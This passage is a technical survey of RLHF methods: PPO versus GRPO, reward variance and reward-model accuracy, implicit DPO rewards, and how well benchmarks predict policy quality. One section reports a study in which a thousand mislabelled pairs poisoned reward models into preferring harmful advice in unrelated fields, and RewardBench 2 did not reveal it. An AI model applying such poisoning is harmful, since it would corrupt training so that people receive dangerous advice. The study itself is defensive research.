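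One study made two changes to PPO. Value pretraining freezes the policy, samples responses from it and trains the value model on their final rewards before PPO begins. Decoupled GAE then uses λ = 1 for the value model's targets and a smaller λ for the policy's advantages. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, PPO alone scored 5.6%. Value pretraining raised this to 29.4%, and both changes together raised it to 41.9%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. Pretraining for 100 steps worked better than for 50 or 150.

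Yuan and colleagues claim that combining the two values of λ adds no bias to the policy update. Their derivation removes the baseline, but the value model's predictions still appear in the returns whenever λ is below 1, so errors in those predictions can bias the update.

Later work has not settled on one recipe:

- *Bringing Value Models Back* found value pretraining and λ = 1 insufficient, and has the value model reason in words before it predicts a value.
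- *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) limits predictions to the possible range of rewards and can show the value model a reference answer that the policy doesn't see. It matched or beat methods that compare groups of responses, while using one response per prompt. The comparison did not count the computation needed to train the value model.
- *EasyPPO* (2026) reduces the influence of prompts with noisy returns on the value model's training. It also excludes overlong responses from the policy's update but not from the value model's.

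### Doing without a value model

GRPO removes the need for these repairs because its baseline is a group's average reward instead of a value model's prediction. It also saves the memory that a value model and its optimiser would use, which Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate at 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives this saving as one of two reasons why methods without a value model became the default for language models.

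GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, though methods like DATC can reweight it using reward gradients. In the four-token example, with an average reward of 0.5 and no division by the spread, "The" gets +0.5 when the answer is Canberra and −0.5 when it is Sydney. These credits cancel over many responses, so the average update is right. In a long response, thousands of irrelevant tokens add this kind of noise, and reducing it takes more samples. A prompt also provides no training signal when every response in the group gets the same reward.

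The choice therefore depends on the number of responses per update. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, approximate the cosine similarity between an estimated policy gradient and the true one as

c / √(1 + ν/B),

where B is the number of responses, ν measures the noise and c is the similarity that remains when the noise has averaged out. An inaccurate value model lowers c if the algorithm relies on its predictions in place of rewards, but it usually lowers ν too. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 500, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000:

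| Responses per update | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 5,722 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 65,536 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Wei and colleagues found this pattern in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. On mathematics problems, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9–2.7 points with 4 or 16 responses per update, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with 1,024 or more. On longer computer-terminal tasks of up to 64 turns, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 responses, and the methods tied at 2,048. On HalfCheetah with 200 steps per episode, two of the three versions of PPO were still ahead of GRPO at 65,536.

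The computation needed changes in the same way. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 responses, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computation. The terminal results come from one training run per setting, so some of the differences may not be reliable. PPO's value model also had help from reference solutions or the tests used for grading, which are not always available.

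Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks where a program checks the answer. With a learned reward model, a noisy or biased final score would limit both methods, and more accurate credit assignment would not correct it. Nikulkov ran PPO with a learned reward and 256 responses per policy update, but did not test GRPO. On mathematics problems, GRPO with 256 responses had caught up only with the version of PPO that relied least on its value model's predictions. It needed 1,024 to catch up with the other two. These experiments therefore don't show whether a value model is worth the extra compute in ordinary chat training. The case for using one is stronger in long agent tasks, where each response takes a lot of compute to generate.

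## Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Papers on reward models report three outcomes as improvement:

- Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset as the training pairs.
- Accuracy on new kinds of prompt or response, as in RewardBench.
- The quality of the policy that trains on the scores, according to a separate judge.

A more accurate reward model does not always train a better policy. Accuracy is a good guide to which reward model will work best for best-of-n sampling, but a much weaker guide for reinforcement learning, especially among reward models that are already fairly good. Many papers still measure only accuracy, because each measurement of policy quality takes a full reinforcement learning run. Accuracy can also change in different directions on different test sets. CROME's edits slightly lowered it on held-out pairs but raised it on RewardBench.

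### The same ranking with different spreads

A reward model's accuracy depends on which response it scores higher, not on the size of the gap between the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this gap matters for policy-gradient training.

Suppose a policy writes a good response half the time and a fair one half the time, and almost never writes gibberish. Three reward models score these responses on the same scale, from −1 to 1:

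| Reward model | Good | Fair | Gibberish | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance | First update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Narrow | 1 | 0.9 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.0025 | 0.025 |
| Inaccurate | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

Reward variance is the variance of one reward model's scores across the policy's responses, not the spread of several models' scores for one response. If the policy generates the good response with probability σ(z), the first update is the derivative of the expected reward with respect to z. With small steps, the policy takes ten times as long to reach 90% good responses with the narrow model as with the wide one. It gets there fastest with the inaccurate model, whose mistake about gibberish does no harm as long as the policy generates no gibberish.

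A KL penalty adds to the problem. With β = 0.1, the best policy under the narrow model writes the good response only 73% of the time, compared with over 99.9% under the wide model.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount, whether measured by the true reward or the learned one, is at least proportional to (reward variance)^(−1/3). When the variance is low, the gradient and the higher derivatives are small, so the gradient can't grow quickly. For policies with a separate parameter for every response, they also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model yet fast with an almost completely inaccurate one, and that the best reward model can differ from one policy to another.

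The theory does not cover GRPO's division of rewards by their spread. That division would give the wide and narrow models the same advantages here, but it would also magnify noise. Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking of responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

### Reward variance in experiments

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as the gold reward model and Pythia-2.8B as the policy. They trained five reward models, varying the share of prompts whose training pairs came from the policy itself instead of the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. All the models' scores were on a common scale.

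| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed model raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the learned models and could decline. The gain in gold score after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was the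 highest, at 0.94.

These correlations come from only six reward models, and the compressed one has a large effect on them. The other five rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's responses, so their results can't show which of the two matters. The compressed model is good evidence that low variance can slow training, but it is an artificial case, and it is less clear how often ordinary reward models have this problem.

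High reward variance isn't enough to ensure a better policy either. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model depended on the policy. The model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training increased the reward from this model the most, but this did not lead to a higher gold score.

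Developers can measure reward variance without new labels by scoring a sample of the policy's responses. This would be a sensible check after invariance training, which deliberately narrows some reward gaps.

### Why implicit reward models generalise differently

A policy π trained with DPO also defines a reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where π₀ is the starting model. This is an implicit reward model. An explicit one has a scoring head. Both can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss, yet earlier studies found that implicit models tend to generalise worse. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, argue that they rely too much on individual tokens.

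Suppose every response is a single token, "Yes" is the chosen response and "No" the rejected one, and training updates only the network's last layer. The implicit reward gap depends only on the logits of "Yes" and "No", so training changes only the weights that produce those two logits. The logits of "Sure" and "Nope" don't change, so their rewards stay equal and neither ranks above the other. Razin and colleagues prove that accuracy on unseen tokens stays at exactly 50% in this setting, however long training lasts.

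An explicit reward model computes a response's score from the network's hidden state after the response, using a linear head. Suppose this state is (1, 0.2) for "Yes", (−1, 0.2) for "No", (0.9, 0.3) for "Sure" and (−0.8, 0.1) for "Nope". Training the model to score "Yes" above "No" moves the head's weights in the direction (2, 0), the difference between their hidden states. This also raises the score of "Sure" and lowers that of "Nope", although neither word appeared in the training data.

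With longer responses, an implicit model can do worse than chance. Token probabilities must sum to one, so making "Yes" more likely can make "Sure" less likely in a similar context. One small test trained implicit and explicit models to prefer four handwritten statements of agreement to four of disagreement. Both kinds of model ranked the original statements perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

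The larger tests used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 |
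| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The results only partly fit the explanation. If implicit models rely more on exact wording, paraphrasing should hurt them more, but the explicit models' lead on chat shrank from 10.6 points to 6.3. Razin and colleagues argue that held-out chat already differs from the training data mainly in wording. The gap on RewardBench mathematics is much larger, though the boxed answers in that test could account for part of it. Implicit models also did better on mathematics and code after training on chat, which the theory doesn't explain.

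The paper gives stronger evidence against three other explanations:

- **Implicit models must learn to write good responses as well as judge them.** Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit model was 99.3% accurate on new networks, compared with 98.0% for the explicit one, but could not write a single correct route. The reward is a ratio, so a correct response can gain a high reward while remaining extremely unlikely.
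- **Hidden states partway through a response are misleading.** Training explicit models on these states as well did not explain the gap.
- **The starting model π₀ distorts the reward.** Removing it from the formula did not explain the gap either.

These experiments measured accuracy but did not train policies on the two kinds of reward. The explicit models separated responses more widely, which should help reinforcement learning if the earlier paper is right that reward variance matters.

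### A thousand pairs can change much more than their topic

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow harmful task can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, found something similar in reward models. They fine-tuned two strong public reward models, which had already trained on 26 million comparisons, each on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice. In every pair, plausible but harmful advice was labelled as better than sound advice. One language model wrote the training pairs and another wrote the 799 test pairs, so a reward model could not do well just by recognising the first model's style.

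Before fine-tuning, the Llama-based reward model preferred the harmful response in none of the test pairs. On pairs from the seven other fields, such as law, careers and home safety, it preferred the harmful response in 86% after fine-tuning on medical advice and 97% after fine-tuning on financial advice. The effect was weaker on open-ended questions that were not about everyday advice, where the model preferred the harmful response 17% of the time after the medical fine-tuning and 37% after the financial fine-tuning.

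As a control, Puri and Prakash fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the more polite one was labeled as preferred. This model preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of test pairs. Polite answers tended to be less specific, and the harmful answers were also more reassuring, so the control may have taught the model a little of the same preference.

RewardBench 2 would not have given a clear warning. The Llama-based model's overall score fell from 83.8 to 79.0 with the financial data and to 78.5 with the medical data, but both scores were still above the unmodified Qwen-based model's 77.9. The benchmark also did not show that the average score gap between sound and harmful advice had shrunk from 37 points to about 3, even in the control. A gap that small could slow policy training unless developers rescaled the scores.

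The spread to other fields makes sense because the labels consistently reverse one feature, whether advice is harmful, and the network already represents that feature across many topics. The same kind of generalisation lets a reward model learn useful preferences from few labels. A small set of labels with a consistent mistake could therefore do damage well outside its topic.

Puri and Prakash also trained the underlying language models on the same data. With DPO, the Llama model's preference for harmful responses rose from 25% to about 70%, a smaller rise than in the reward model. But the comparison may understate how much DPO changed the model's preferences, because DPO's implicit reward subtracts the starting model's likelihood for each response, and Puri and Prakash measured likelihood without subtracting it.

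Almost every setting had only one training run, and both reward models came from the same developer. The team did not train a policy on the altered reward models, so the harm to a policy is plausible but untested.

### Do benchmark scores predict policy quality?

Three studies compared reward models' benchmark scores with the quality of the policies they produced. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models with best-of-n sampling and 17 with PPO. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that write reasons before their verdict. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) introduced CARB, a benchmark of cultural knowledge, and compared it with the general multilingual M-RewardBench.

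| Benchmark measure | How the policy used the rewards | Reward models | Correlation with policy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | 113 | 0.87 |
| RewardBench 2 | PPO | 17 | 0.72 |
| RewardBench 2, no flipped labels | PPO | 14 | −0.72 |
| HelpSteer3, correct verdict | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 0.37 |
| HelpSteer3, correct verdict and reason | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 0.95 |
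| M-RewardBench | GRPO | 17 | Below 0.32 |
| CARB | GRPO | 17 | Above 0.77 |

The two PPO correlations are calculated from the scores in Malik and colleagues' appendix. They deliberately trained three of the reward models on flipped labels, and the correlation changes sign when those three are excluded. The original RewardBench gives a correlation of −0.81 for the same 14 models, so the result isn't specific to the new version.

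Higher accuracy probably did not make the policies worse. Five of the 14 reward models had high benchmark scores but trained worse policies, and these five either started from a different language model than the policy did or trained on comparisons with different kinds of prompt. The reward model with the highest score, 72.6, produced a policy that scored 54.5, barely above its starting score of 54.1. A better-matched reward model that scored 55.5 produced the best policy, at 60.7. Among the nine well-matched models, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, while policy scores ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7.

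Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own starting model, instead of using the published reward model directly. They also chose a fairly weak model to write the responses for best-of-n sampling. Stronger models' responses varied too little in quality, so the correlation of 0.87 may not hold for them.

Lai and colleagues found two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got worse even as its reward rose. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave the wrong reason for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

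Much of the low correlation for verdicts comes from RRM-32B. For the six other judges, the correlations calculated from the published scores are 0.65–0.81 for verdicts alone and 0.81–0.92 for verdicts with correct reasons, depending on the benchmark. Checking reasons still predicts policy quality better, but by a much smaller margin. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and also judged whether the other models' reasons matched them.

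A benchmark that resembles the intended use seems to predict performance better than a general one. In the cultural study, CARB (called CARE in the paper's results section) predicted performance on cultural tasks well, while the general benchmark predicted very little. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) makes a similar claim for tests of individual users' preferences.

### A fair test of data efficiency

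A test of whether a method needs fewer labels should give the method and its baseline the same annotation budget, rather than the same number of examples. Suppose a plain preference label takes five minutes and one with a written reason takes seven. With 1,000 hours of annotation, the test should compare 12,000 plain labels with about 8,600 labels that include reasons. The hours should include time spent on repeated judgements and discarded pairs. If a stronger language model writes edits or critiques for the method, the baseline should get direct judgements from that model at the same cost.

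The methods being compared should also use the same amount of computation. An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much computation to train as one, and the baseline could use the same amount for a larger reward model or more policy samples. The total should include scoring responses during policy training, which takes a lot of computation for judges that write reasons.

The test should cover several numbers of labels, such as 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 comparisons. Testing at only one number shows which policy is better but not how many labels the new method saves. If the baseline needs 40,000 labels to match the policy quality that the new method reaches with 10,000, the new method needs a quarter as many labels at that level of quality. The advantage can also shrink as data grows, as GRM's lead on RewardBench did.

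Each comparison needs the same starting policy and prompts, and the reward models should all suit that policy equally well. Researchers should put the reward models' scores on a common scale and tune the KL penalty and training length separately for each method, using prompts outside the final test. Otherwise a method could win just because it changed the size of the rewards. Researchers should also measure policy quality throughout training, because the method that leads early may overoptimise later.

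Human judges should compare the final policies without knowing which method produced them. A language model is a cheaper judge, but it should not be one that supplied labels, edits or rewards for training, and people should check a sample of its judgements. With 800 prompts and one judgement on each, a policy that truly wins 55% of comparisons has about an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant advantage. That calculation covers only two particular policies, so comparing the methods also requires several training runs with each method.
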